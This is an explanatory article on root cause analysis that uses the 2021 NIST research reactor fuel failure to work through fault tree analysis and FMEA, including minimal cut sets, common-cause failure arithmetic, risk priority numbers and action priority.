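# Root cause analysis of safety events: fault trees, FMEA, MORT, HPES and ASSET compared, and their use on AI failures

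## What a root cause analysis is, and the reactor event used as an example

Root cause analysis traces an accident, failure or near miss back to the conditions that made it possible, so that the organisation can correct them and prevent a recurrence. The nuclear, chemical, oil, gas and aviation industries all investigate events for this purpose, but five of the established procedures approach the task differently. Fault tree analysis starts with the unwanted outcome and works down to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with each way each part can fail and works up to the consequences. The Management Oversight and Risk Tree (MORT) is a large tree of questions about controls and management. With the Human Performance Enhancement System (HPES), investigators concentrate on why people acted as they did. With ASSET, named after the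 Assessment of Safety Significant Events Teams of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), they ask why nobody had found the weakness beforehand.

A fuel failure at a research reactor in Maryland on 3 February 2021 is a good worked example for all five methods. The operator's root cause analysis and the regulator's objections to it are public, and outside consultants later graded the analysis criterion by criterion.

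### The fuel failure of 3 February 2021

The reactor belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory. NIST's Center for Neutron Research (NCNR) runs it at up to 20 megawatts. The operators shut it down about every seven weeks to refuel. They stand on top of the reactor and work with special tools. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that they cannot see the fuel go into place.

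Each fuel element stands between a lower and an upper grid plate. A latch at its head must rotate into a notch in the upper plate, because the flow of coolant can push an unlatched element out of position. The latch can also come to rest in a "window" in the element itself, where it does not secure the element. The reactor's licence therefore required one of three checks after every refuelling: measuring the element's height with the main pumps running, turning its head in the latching direction only, or looking at it.

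Inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactor, investigated the event for thirteen months. They interviewed the staff and watched video of the refuelling, and their findings are in *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Special Inspection Report No. 05000184/2022201* (2022). On 4 January 2021 the day shift placed element S-1175, which appears on the video to latch properly. The operators then checked its height with a metal gauge. They had trouble getting the tool onto the element and probably knocked the latch out of its notch and into the window. The difference in height was too small for the gauge to show.

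That evening a second crew set out to do the check the licence required. One of the two operators had never done it or trained for it, and the other had done it once, more than two years before. Their crew chief was in the control room. They used no written procedure, turned the tool the wrong way, and bypassed a clutch meant to prevent this. According to Physics Today's *Radiation incident at NIST reactor is linked to staff turnover*, the crew attributed an odd height reading to new tools that handled differently from the old ones, and the newly licensed operator did not know that a badly latched element could cause a radiation incident.

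Possible exposure to COVID-19 among the staff then delayed the start-up by a month, during which operators switched the main coolant pumps on and off more than 40 times. Newton (2022), the centre's deputy director, argued that this routine switching pushed the element out of the coolant flow.

On the morning of 3 February the operators paused at 10 megawatts, as their procedure prescribed, and at 9.10 began to raise the power to 20. Forty-five seconds later, at about 17 megawatts, power dropped to roughly half the maximum, though no one had touched the controls, and radiation readings climbed. At 9.12 the monitor in the exhaust stack reached its alarm level, which automatically shut down the reactor and sealed the confinement building. There had been a warning during the start-up, when the power reading oscillated by close to 5 per cent, much as it had in the past with unlatched elements,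 but the start-up procedure set no numerical limit for abnormal oscillations. NIST at first put the oscillations at 1 to 2 per cent and corrected the figure only after the inspectors questioned it.

Cameras later showed the element tilted and standing three to four inches too high, with once-molten metal on its latching mechanism and on the lower grid plate. Its cladding had exceeded the 450 °C safety limit. Fission products contaminated six people according to the NRC and ten according to Newton, who gives the highest dose as 1.1 rem. The dose outside the site stayed below 0.5 millirem, and the annual public limit is 100 millirem. The reactor was idle for more than two years before the NRC let it restart, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Special Inquiry into the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Oversight*.

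### What NIST found, and what its reviewers made of it

A working group of NIST's own technical staff identified five root causes, and a subcommittee of its safety committee added two. NIST's *Oct. 4 Update on the NCNR*, from 2021, gives the full list:

1. Operator training and qualification fell short of what the work demanded.
2. Written procedures left out steps needed to make sure that the fuel latched.
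3. Nobody enforced compliance with the procedures.
4. The tools for checking the latch were inadequate.
5. Management did not properly oversee the staffing of refuelling.
6. The centre managed change poorly.
7. The operations group had a culture of complacency.

The NRC's inspectors thought these causes were reasonable but the analysis was incomplete. The working group had discussed two earlier unlatchings, in 1981 and 1993. The inspectors learned of others in 1984, 1986, 2003, 2004, 2008 and 2009, all with almost no paperwork. International reviewers had recommended a programme for tracking and correcting faults as early as 2012, and an October 2019 audit had found complacency. Neither of NIST's two reports treated this failure to act on known problems as a cause. The inspectors also faulted NIST for not discussing a mechanical failure of the latch, even if only to rule it out.

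An NRC order of August 2022 then required NIST to commission an outside assessment. The five consultants who carried it out (Independent Nuclear Safety Consultant, 2023) expected NIST's corrections to prevent another undetected latching failure, but found its root cause analysis too shallow. NIST had not used a fault tree or an FMEA to establish what went wrong mechanically, or a barrier analysis to establish which defences should have held. Several of its root causes looked like symptoms to the consultants. For example, "inadequate training" doesn't explain why the training was inadequate. The consultants also found 21 earlier cases of unlatched fuel.

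### The terms, applied to the event

The NRC Office of the Inspector General names the unlatched element as the direct cause of the event. The other entries in the right-hand column illustrate the terms and are not official findings.

| Term | Meaning | In the NIST event |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An unplanned sequence of occurrences that harmed safety or could have | Everything from the refuelling on 4 January to the release on 3 February |
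| Direct cause | The failure or condition that immediately produced an occurrence | The unlatched fuel element |
| Contributing factor | A condition that made the event more likely or worse but would not have produced it alone | More than 40 cycles of the coolant pumps |
| Root cause | An underlying cause whose correction should prevent recurrence | Training that left operators unable to do the latch check |
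| Latent weakness | A defect present before the event and not yet corrected | Replacement tools that made the height check unreliable |
| Barrier | Anything physical, technical or administrative that keeps a hazard from what it could harm | The latch, the latch check, the automatic shutdown, the confinement building |
| Corrective action | A change made to prevent recurrence, with an owner and a date | A visual check that every element has latched |

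The labels are less clear-cut in practice. A direct cause is always the direct cause of a particular occurrence. The unlatched element explains why the fuel moved, while the lack of coolant inside it explains why it melted. One fact can also have two labels. NIST replaced its refuelling tools between 2016 and 2020, and with the new dimensions a height check could no longer distinguish a full latch from a partial one. This is a latent weakness that also falls under the fourth of NIST's root causes.

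### Where to stop asking why

Ziedelis and Noel (2012), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), complained in *Application and Selection of Nuclear Event Investigation Methods, Tools and Techniques* of ambiguities and misunderstandings in the field's vocabulary. "Root cause" is a good example. It is defined either as the deepest cause that management can fix or as the deepest cause regardless of whether management can fix it. The choice of definition sets the stop rule, the criterion by which an investigator stops asking why.

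The evening crew failed to do the latch check properly. The operators had almost no practice, the inspectors found no training records on refuelling, and experienced people had been leaving for years. Under the first definition, an investigator can stop about there, because a manager can set up a training programme and plan for departures. Under the second, the investigator must at least also ask why the centre struggled to keep and replace its operators. Phillips (2022), one of four outside experts who reviewed the case for NIST, pointed to pay, because other federal bodies, such as the NRC, could offer operators much more. The centre's management could not solve that on its own. The NRC Office of the Inspector General also found that the NRC, which regulates the reactor, had not directly observed a latch check there in the five years before the event. No manager at NIST can fix the NRC's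 inspection programme, so the first definition excludes it as a root cause, however much it mattered.

The first rule produces recommendations that somebody can carry out, but the root causes it identifies depend on whose management counts. The head of the reactor cannot close the pay gap, though the director of NIST perhaps could. An organisation that defines management narrowly will tend to find its root causes among operators and procedures. The second rule avoids this problem but does not specify where to stop, which is one reason some safety researchers reject the idea of a root cause altogether.

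The Independent Nuclear Safety Consultant's compromise was to keep asking why until the causes lay beyond the organisation's control, then return to those within it. The consultants marked NIST deficient on this point because they could not tell whether anyone had traced the causes that far. They also set four tests for a root cause: the problem would not have occurred without it, correcting it stops the problem from recurring, correcting it also prevents similar problems, and the organisation can realistically correct it.

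NIST had not applied these tests. Its second root cause, the incomplete latching procedure, fails the first test when taken alone, because the evening crew never opened the procedure and a complete one would probably have changed nothing that night. It passes only together with the third root cause, that nobody enforced the use of procedures. This is a reason to examine the seven causes jointly, which the consultants found no sign that NIST had done.

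### The usual course of an investigation

Investigators first screen a reported problem by seriousness and decide how deeply to investigate it. Ziedelis and Noel distinguish three depths: troubleshooting, an investigation of the apparent cause, and a full root cause analysis. They want fixed criteria and thresholds for the choice, because people relying on their own opinion tend to choose the quick option. They also argue that investigators can learn as much from a near miss as from a major accident, since the root causes are typically the same and only luck separates the outcomes. The partly melted fuel element was obviously serious, but the unlatchings of the 2000s were near misses of the same kind, and NIST let them pass with almost no record.

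Investigators next have to secure the evidence before memories fade or somebody tidies up. NIST's working group had video, logs, emails and interviews. Investigators also need to keep the raw data. The working group made a mistake about the power oscillations because of differences between a chart recorder and the data acquisition system, and NIST could correct it because the start-up data still existed.

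Investigators use the evidence to reconstruct the sequence of events, often as an event and causal factor chart, which is a timeline of occurrences with the conditions and failed barriers attached to each. The working group drew one. The causal analysis begins only after this step, and it should include explanations that turn out to be wrong, with the reasons for dropping them. Investigators should also check where else the same fault exists and where else the same cause is at work. NIST checked for the fault and found three more elements whose latches had not turned fully into their notches, though all three had stayed in place. It did not check whether the same causes affected other work, although if training for refuelling was poor, training for other tasks may have been poor too.

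Corrective actions follow, and some are much stronger than others. NIST replaced the height check with a visual one, which changes what an operator can know before start-up. To address the culture of complacency, NIST resolved to develop a plan. Follow-up reviews can reveal such differences. When the Independent Nuclear Safety Consultant sampled 15 corrective actions that NIST had marked as closed, seven had weaknesses in their closure, such as missing evidence, and four relied on a promise to do something later. NIST had not scheduled any reviews of whether the actions worked.

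### Methods and tools

This sequence does not specify how to do the causal analysis, and the five procedures compared here are not all of the same kind. The IAEA's 2015 reference manual, *Root Cause Analysis Following an Event at a Nuclear Installation*, distinguishes methods, which guide a whole investigation, from tools, which do one job within it. It classes HPES, MORT and ASSET as methods, and the fault tree and FMEA as tools, along with interviewing and barrier analysis. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. For example, the consultants who reviewed NIST's work listed both MORT and the fault tree as common methods.

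Engineers can draw a fault tree before anything has gone wrong, to see which failures a design could not withstand, or after an event, to see which failures could explain it. Designers mainly use FMEA to anticipate failures, applying it part by part to a system that still works. Investigators can also use it after an event to list the parts that might have broken.

An HPES investigation can include a fault tree, so investigators often don't need to choose between the two. According to IAEA guidance, no single technique is best for all events. The NIST investigation lacked an analysis tool. The working group supposed that a knock from the handling tool had released the latch, and it showed in an addendum that quite a small knock could partly release it. This doesn't establish that a knock did so on 4 January, and the Independent Nuclear Safety Consultant wanted a fault tree, or something like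 it, to compare that explanation with others.

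## Fault tree analysis: which combinations of failures could have produced the event

A fault tree is a branching diagram in which a symbol at each junction shows whether one failure alone can cause the outcome above it or several must happen together.

Bell Telephone Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s because the US Air Force wanted to know how likely a Minuteman nuclear missile was to launch by accident. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell and dates their work to about 1961. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, cites a Bell study of September 1962 as the source of the idea and assigns seven contractors to draw fault trees for their own equipment. The contractors had to calculate the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches, find the failures that contributed too much to those probabilities, and recommend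 corrections. Boeing then adapted the technique to aircraft.

NASA was slower to adopt fault tree analysis. According to its *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry turned to probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. In 1981 the NRC published what became the standard text, *Fault Tree Handbook* (NUREG-0492), in which Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues set down the rules they had been teaching to NRC staff and contractors since 1975.

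### How an analyst builds the tree

The analyst first picks the top event, the unwanted outcome at the head of the tree, and writes down exactly what goes wrong and when. A top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific makes it too narrow. For the NIST reactor, "something goes wrong with the fuel" would be too general. "The reactor starts up with an unsecured fuel element" is about right, because the checks after refuelling exist to prevent that.

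The analyst then asks what could immediately cause the top event and connects the answers to it through a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the inputs is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* recommends an OR gate if the lower event would by itself bring about the higher one. Otherwise, the analyst works out what else it takes and uses an AND gate. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test, so these causes are joined by an OR gate. A plant with two diesel generators and a battery loses all its on-site direct current only if all three fail, so these failures are joined by an AND gate.

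The analyst repeats this for each answer, one level at a time, because skipping a level makes it easy to miss a cause. The fuel at NIST melted because too little coolant flowed through the element. An analyst who goes straight from the melted fuel to the latch never asks whether debris could have blocked the flow instead.

Vesely and colleagues also have a "no miracles" rule, under which the analyst must assume that a part works normally if doing so would pass the fault on. At NIST, the coolant pumps worked as designed, and their flow probably pushed the loose element out of place. The analyst may not assume that a chance pump failure would prevent the accident.

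The handbook distinguishes three kinds of component fault, and the latch could have any of them. In a primary fault, the latch fails in conditions it should withstand, for example because a part has worn. In a secondary fault, it fails in conditions it was not designed for, such as a hard knock from a tool. In a command fault, the latch itself works properly but moves at the wrong moment or in the wrong way because of a faulty command, as when an operator turns the tool in the wrong direction and the latch turns with it.

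The branches end in basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. For a tree with probabilities, Vesely and colleagues advise stopping at failures for which data exist. This rule differs from both stopping rules for root causes. Engineers have data on how often relays fail, but hardly any on how often a laboratory fails to replace its retiring operators, so a tree with probabilities tends to end before it reaches management failures.

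### Minimal cut sets

A large tree is hard to judge by eye, so the analyst reduces it to its minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event, but only if all of them occur. Suppose two pumps supply a reactor with water through a single valve, and either pump is enough. The top event "no water reaches the reactor" has two minimal cut sets. One contains only the closed valve, and the other contains the failures of both pumps. The valve deserves attention first because it can stop the flow on its own.

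The reduction uses Boolean algebra, in which a plus sign stands for OR and a multiplication dot for AND. Two rules remove most of the redundancy:

- X · X = X, because requiring the same failure twice adds nothing.
- X + X · Y = X, because if X is enough by itself, the combination of X and Y is superfluous.

The handbook's longer example is a pump that takes 60 seconds to fill a pressure tank. A pressure switch should then stop the pump, with a timer as a backup. The tree for a burst tank has five minimal cut sets. Two contain a single failure, either the tank giving way or the relay that should cut off the pump sticking closed. The other three combine a failed pressure switch with a second fault. Vesely and colleagues rank the relay as the leading contributor and would add a second relay. They also found a worse mistake in the design: "We are monitoring the controls instead of the parameter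 of interest". The timer measures how long the power has been on, but the danger comes from the pressure, so they would replace the timer with a relief valve.

NIST's height check had the same weakness because it measured how high the element stood, not whether the latch was in its notch.

### A tree for the NIST reactor

The following tree is an illustration, not an official finding, and its probabilities are invented. In this tree, a refuelling leaves an element unsecured with probability 0.01. The day shift then checks the element's height and the evening crew checks its latch, and each check misses an unsecured element with probability 0.1.

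- Top event: the reactor starts up with an unsecured element (AND gate)
  - U: the refuelling leaves an element unsecured, 0.01
  - Both checks miss it (AND gate)
    - A: the height check misses it, 0.1
    - B: the latch check misses it, 0.1

Both gates are AND gates, so there is only one minimal cut set, {U, A, B}. If the three events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

1. Both checks miss the element: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
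2. The top event occurs: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

At one refuelling every seven weeks, this amounts to one start-up with an unsecured element in about 1,350 years.

This result depends heavily on the two checks failing independently. In general, the probability that both fail is P(A) × P(B given A), where A is the first check failing and B is the second failing. If whatever defeats the first check always defeats the second too, P(B given A) is 1 and the second check adds no protection. Vesely and colleagues warn that such dependencies may make the true probabilities of cut sets with two or more events much higher than the calculated ones.

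### When the checks share a cause

The two checks at NIST had a lot in common. Both crews used the new tools, neither was well trained, and the same managers failed to enforce the procedures for both.

The beta-factor model is a simple way to allow for this. The analyst splits each check's failure probability into a part of its own and a part due to a common-cause failure, which disables both checks at once. Beta is the shared fraction. Suppose that it is 20 per cent, which is also an invented figure:

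1. The shared cause, C, disables both checks: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
2. Each check fails for reasons of its own: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
3. Both fail for reasons of their own: 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064.
4. Both checks miss the element, by either route: 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264, or about 0.026.
5. The top event occurs: 0.01 × 0.0264 = 0.000264, or about 0.00026.

The fourth step counts twice the small chance that both routes occur together, so it slightly overstates the result. The exact figure is 0.0263.

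The cut sets change as well. From here on, A and B stand only for each check's own failures. The height check fails if A or C occurs, and the latch check fails if B or C occurs, so both fail if (A + C) · (B + C). Multiplied out, this is A · B + A · C + C · B + C · C. By the first rule C · C is just C, and by the second rule C absorbs the two middle terms, which leaves A · B + C. With the unsecured element, this gives two minimal cut sets:

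| Assumption | Minimal cut set | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | {U, A, B} | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Shared cause | {U, C} | 0.01 × 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Shared cause | {U, A, B} | 0.01 × 0.08 × 0.08 | 0.000064 |
| Shared cause, total | | 0.0002 + 0.000064 | 0.000264 |

The expected interval between such start-ups falls from 1,350 years to about 510, although each check on its own is about as reliable as before. Even a beta of 5 per cent would raise the probability of the top event to 0.00014.

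Adding more checks of the same kind doesn't remove the shared cause of failure. A third independent check would cut the original 0.0001 to 0.00001, but a third check exposed to the shared cause lowers 0.000264 only to about 0.000205. No number of additional checks like it can bring the figure below 0.0002. The same arithmetic applies to any checkers with a common background, including AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

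The real reactor was probably worse off than this. With the new tools, the height check was almost certain to miss a partly latched element. Treating that miss as certain removes it from the cut set and leaves {U, B}, which gives the top event a probability of 0.001 with the original 0.1 for the latch check. The evening crew had so little practice that their latch check was also close to certain to fail, which reduces the cut set to little more than U alone.

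The two events were not independent, because the operators probably knocked the latch loose while measuring the height. The height check therefore also belongs under U, as one of the ways an element can become unsecured. The value of 0.01 is also too low, because at that rate the 21 earlier cases of unlatched fuel would have taken about 280 years to occur.

### Which failure matters most

Analysts use importance measures to decide where an improvement would help most. One of the simplest is the Fussell–Vesely importance of a basic event: the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing it. In the tree with the shared cause, the figures are:

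- Unsecured element (U): 0.000264 / 0.000264 = 1
- Shared cause (C): 0.0002 / 0.000264 = 0.76
- Each check's own failures (A or B): 0.000064 / 0.000264 = 0.24

The shares add up to more than 1 because each cut set counts towards every event in it. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the probability of the top event by 38 per cent, while halving that of one check's own failures would lower it by only 12 per cent. A manager with money for one improvement should therefore give the two checks different tools or different training before trying to improve either one. Making the latch harder to dislodge would be better still, if feasible, because halving U would halve the whole risk.

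After an accident, investigators can also use the measure to decide where to look first. If the top event has occurred and the model is right, there is a 76 per cent chance that the shared cause contributed to it, though this doesn't prove what caused any particular event.

The second digit of these figures is not very reliable. Vesely and colleagues write that in a fault tree "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)", because the order of magnitude of the failure rate is what matters. They consider the calculated values for trees without single-event cut sets useful mainly for comparisons. Even quite large errors in the invented numbers would leave the shared cause ranked above the separate failures, though they would change the 510-year figure.

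### Striking out branches after an event

Unlike a designer, who wants to know which cut sets could occur, an investigator knows that one of them did. In the method the IAEA describes, investigators draw every path that could have led to the event, including those they think improbable, and then look for evidence against each one. They strike out the paths that the evidence refutes until only the actual one remains. A cause-and-effect analysis, in which investigators work back from the event by asking why, has a similar shape but contains only the branches that failed, whereas the fault tree also keeps the rejected explanations.

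A fault tree for element S-1175 could look like this, with "the latch was out of its notch at start-up" as the top event and an OR gate beneath it. NIST did not draw such a tree, and the verdicts are illustrations based on the published facts.

| Possible explanation | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The latch never entered its notch when the day shift placed the element | The video appears to show that it latched properly | Unlikely |
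| The day shift knocked it out during the height check | The operators had trouble getting the tool onto the element, and NIST showed that quite a small knock can partly release a latch | Likely but unproven |
| The evening crew turned it out | They turned the tool the wrong way and bypassed the clutch | Open; it matters whether the odd height reading came before or after the turn |
| The latch was defective | NIST's reports did not discuss this | Open until someone examines the latch |
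| The coolant flow worked it loose during the following month | Three other latches that were only partly in their notches stayed in place | Doubtful |

The working group's explanation, the knock during the height check, is still the best one, but two others remain open. To test the evening crew explanation, the investigators would go back to the interviews and the video to establish the order of events. To check for a defect, they would need to examine the latch, though the melting may have destroyed some of the evidence. A single mishap with one element cannot explain the three other partly turned latches, so the investigators would also have to look for something that affected all four, such as the new tools.

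According to the IAEA, a fault tree can show investigators where to concentrate early on, help them track their progress during the work, and let them check near the end that they have covered every scenario. The IAEA also recommends fault trees for recurring faults, because these tend to have a common set of causes. Unlatched fuel at NIST was such a fault. If the centre had drawn a tree after the 1993 unlatching, the staff could have gone back to it after each later one and seen which branches kept recurring.

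### What the tree leaves out

The IAEA's main reservation is that a fault tree is better at identifying how an event happened than why. In its example, a relay failed because of too much current. The tree may point clearly to the relay, but investigators still have to find out where the excess current came from. At NIST, a finished tree might have established that the gauge dislodged the latch, but it would not have explained why the centre had bought tools that made the height check unreliable, or why nobody noticed for years.

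Elimination also works only if the true explanation is on the list. Vesely and colleagues concede that a fault tree covers only the faults the analyst considers credible. The IAEA calls such trees opinion-driven and advises bringing in specialists. This is a serious problem when an organisation investigates itself. If the operators at NIST had regarded the height check as harmless, a tree drawn by their colleagues could easily have lacked the branch in which the check itself causes the damage. Someone who doesn't share the organisation's assumptions is more likely to add it.

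Investigators can answer the first objection by extending the branches further down. The IAEA has found that this often leads to the same general weaknesses, such as poor training, high staff turnover and badly designed procedures, and seldom to a realistic mix of root causes. NIST arrived at a similar list without a fault tree. MORT at least provides a ready-made tree of management functions, so investigators don't have to invent those branches themselves.

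The IAEA recommends fault trees for events that begin with equipment, but accepts that investigators can also use them for human performance. Defenders of the method can argue that human actions fit into a tree as basic events like any others. Vesely and colleagues include human errors among the faults, such as someone closing a valve by mistake during maintenance. *Methods for accident investigation* (Sklet, 2002) gives a tree for a train accident at Åsta in Norway in which driver error appears alongside a faulty signal, a runaway train and sabotage.

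Fault tree analysis did not always include human error. The ground rules of the Minuteman programme assumed a system "properly connected and properly operated", which left little room for operator error. When Boeing applied the method to aircraft, it required analysts to include both deliberate and inadvertent human error, and used flight simulators to measure what crews could do. It admitted that quantifying human performance was slow and "sometimes painful".

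The reply is correct, and the NIST tree shows that human failures can even dominate the result. But a basic event either occurs or does not, and Vesely and colleagues note that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are hard to model. The evening crew turned the tool, got an odd reading and had an explanation for it, so they neither completed the check nor omitted it. The tree reduces all of this to "the latch check misses the element, 0.1" and leaves out the unfamiliar tools, the absent crew chief and the gaps in one operator's knowledge. These details determine whether another crew would make the same mistake, and an analyst who wants to replace the invented 0.1 with a realistic figure has to collect them by other means.

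## FMEA: how each part or step can fail, and how its risk is ranked

An FMEA starts from the parts of a machine or the steps of a process, whereas a fault tree starts from the top event. The team takes each part or step in turn and lists its failure modes, which are the particular ways it can fail. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick closed or leak, and each of these may have a different effect.

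FMEA dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard, according to *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022). The Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide written for the US military, credits NASA instead. But NASA was founded in 1958, so if Barsalou is right, it can only have developed an existing method further. The best-known military version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), usually called MIL-STD-1629A. Richard Harpster, commenting on a history of the method in Quality Digest, wrote that the department cancelled the standard in August 1998 without replacing it, but that it still appears as a requirement in military quotations.

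The general international standard for FMEA is IEC 60812, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Ford introduced FMEA to the car industry in the 1970s, and the industry has its own guidance. For years, American carmakers wanted their suppliers to follow the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) manual, while German carmakers wanted them to follow the manual of their own association, the VDA, so some suppliers prepared separate analyses for different customers. AIAG and the VDA published a joint handbook in 2019.

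### The worksheet

The team records its work in a table with a row for each failure mode. The columns vary, but most worksheets include the ones below. The right-hand column is an illustration based on the NIST event, not an official finding, and its ratings are invented.

| Column | What the team enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The part or process step | Latch at the head of a fuel element |
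| Function | What the item is for | Secures the element in the upper grid plate |
| Failure mode | How it can fail to do this | The latch rests in the window instead of the notch |
| Effect | What happens as a result | The coolant flow lifts the element, and the fuel overheats and melts |
| Cause | Why it might fail in this way | The gauge knocks the latch during the height check |
| Existing control | What prevents or detects the failure now | Height check and latch check |
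| Rating | How serious, frequent and hard to detect it is | Severity 9, occurrence 3, detection 8 |
| Action | The proposed change, with an owner and a date | A sensor that shows the position of the latch |

The failure mode column is the hardest to fill. The Department of Defense tells analysts to consider at least whether the item could start too early, fail to start, work intermittently, fail to stop, stop while in use, or work poorly. It separates the effects on the item itself, on the assembly it belongs to, and on the whole system. The latch in the wrong position is the local effect, the loose fuel element is the effect on the assembly, and the release of fission products is the end effect.

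Whether a failure is listed as a cause, a mode or an effect therefore depends on the level of the analysis. A loose fuel element is an effect in a worksheet about latches, a failure mode in one about fuel elements, and a cause in one about the reactor core. A team that doesn't choose the level before it starts will enter the same failure several times under different names.

### The risk priority number

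A worksheet can run to hundreds of rows, so the team has to decide which to deal with first. In the procedure that the IAEA describes, the team gives each row three ratings from 1 to 10:

- Severity (S): 1 is insignificant and 10 is catastrophic.
- Occurrence (O): 1 is extremely unlikely and 10 is inevitable.
- Detection (D): 1 means that the controls are certain to detect the problem, and 10 means that they are certain to miss it or that there are none.

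The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three ratings, S × O × D, so it lies between 1 and 1,000. For the latch it is 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. If a sensor reduced the detection rating to 3, the RPN would fall to 9 × 3 × 3 = 81. The sensor would not make the latch less likely to slip or the melting of the fuel less serious. To lower the severity rating, NIST would need a different design, such as one in which an unlatched element could not leave the coolant flow.

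### Why the product misleads

The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. The score falls by more than 60 per cent, from 216 to 81, but the risk could fall by much more or much less, because the scale does not specify how often the checks miss a loose latch at a rating of 8 or at a rating of 3.

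The product can also be the same for a disaster and a nuisance. A failure with ratings of 9, 2 and 5 and one with ratings of 3, 6 and 5 both have an RPN of 90. The first could kill someone, though rarely, while the second is a fairly frequent annoyance. The IAEA's procedure also includes a simpler product, S × O, but this is 18 for both.

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, set out further objections from the engineer John Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as a product of three ratings. The gaps are widest at the top, where 900 is the next value below 1,000. Raising a rating by one point also changes the RPN more in some rows than in others. Raising the severity from 8 to 9 in a row with an occurrence of 3 and a detection of 8 adds 24 to the RPN. Raising it from 3 to 4 when both other ratings are 8 adds 64. The first change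 adds less to the RPN even though it could be the step from a serious accident to a catastrophic one.

### Action priority

The 2019 handbook replaced the RPN with a rating called action priority (AIAG, 2019). The team still rates severity, occurrence and detection, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the ratings. The table gives most weight to severity, less to occurrence and least to detection, and assigns a high, medium or low priority. For a high priority, the team must either improve the controls or record why the present ones are enough. It should do the same for a medium priority, and may do so for a low one.

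| Severity, occurrence, detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 2, 5 | 90 | Medium |
| 3, 6, 5 | 90 | Low |
| 9, 3, 8 (latch, present checks) | 216 | High |
| 9, 3, 3 (latch, with a sensor) | 81 | Low |
| 10, 1, 10 | 100 | Low |

The table distinguishes between the two failures with an RPN of 90, but its last row assigns low priority to any failure with an occurrence rating of 1, even a catastrophic one that nobody could detect. This is reasonable if the cause cannot arise, but if the team is only confident that it won't, one optimistic rating removes the worst failure on the sheet from the list of things to fix.

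Barsalou compared the two systems on 10,000 simulated combinations of ratings. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, which would have required action, and 3,199 had a high action priority. A team using the RPN threshold would have ignored 249 of the high-priority combinations, or about 8 per cent of those the handbook treats as most urgent. Acting on medium priorities as well would have created about as much work as using the RPN. The simulation shows how much work each system creates and where they disagree, but not which is better at identifying the failures that later happen, because none of the combinations belonged to a real product. SAE International (2021), the engineering society, has since added action priority to its FMEA standard, though Barsalou notes that the RPN remains an option there.

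### The criticality formula

MIL-STD-1629A has a quantitative alternative for teams with data on how often parts fail. An FMEA with this addition is called a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA). The criticality number of a failure mode is

Cm = β × α × λp × t

where:

- λp is the failure rate of the part.
- α is the share of the part's failures that take this form.
- β is the probability that this failure mode, once it occurs, leads to the loss in question.
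- t is the operating time, in hours or cycles.

The Reliability Analysis Center illustrates α with a transistor that fails 0.12345 times per million hours. In 57 per cent of failures it leaks too much current, in 34 per cent it breaks down at too low a voltage, and in 9 per cent the circuit stays open. Suppose that a mission lasts 1,000 hours, and that an open circuit ends it with probability 0.5, a leak with probability 0.1 and a low breakdown voltage never. These last figures are invented. The expected losses are:

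1. Open circuit: 0.5 × 0.09 × 0.12345 × 1,000 = 5.6 per million missions.
2. Leak: 0.1 × 0.57 × 0.12345 × 1,000 = 7.0 per million missions.
3. The transistor as a whole: 5.6 + 7.0 = 12.6 per million missions.

The leak is the milder failure but contributes more, because it is over six times as frequent. The third line is the item's criticality number, the sum over all its failure modes in the same severity class. The standard has four severity classes, from catastrophic to minor. Analysts plot the criticality numbers against these classes instead of multiplying by severity. This avoids the main fault of the RPN, since rates, shares and probabilities can validly be multiplied.

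Criticality numbers are still less precise than they look, because the analyst estimates β by judgement within broad bands. For a "probable" loss, β can be anything between 0.1 and 1. The Department of Defense itself advises using the numbers only to set relative priorities. The formula also has no term for detection, and it requires a failure rate, which is available for transistors but not for an operator knocking a latch with a gauge.

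If failure rates are missing, the standard lets analysts choose from five levels of probability, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". It defines each level as a share of the item's overall probability of failure. The Reliability Analysis Center points out that analysts without failure rates don't know this overall probability, so each team has to set its own levels.

### One failure at a time

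The Department of Defense instructs analysts to treat each failure as "the only failure in the system". This keeps the work manageable, because a system of 100 parts with three failure modes each has 300 single failures but almost 45,000 pairs. There are two exceptions. If a failure would go unnoticed, the analyst must also consider the effects of a second failure. If a safety device fails, the analyst must include the condition the device is meant to control.

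Fault tree analysts look for combinations of failures from the start, such as the cut set of an unsecured element and two failed checks. An FMEA worksheet reduces the two checks to a single detection rating. A team that believed the checks were independent might well rate detection at 2, and nothing else in the row would reveal their shared cause of failure. The IAEA lists among the limits of FMEA that it cannot show causal relationships beyond the failure mode under analysis.

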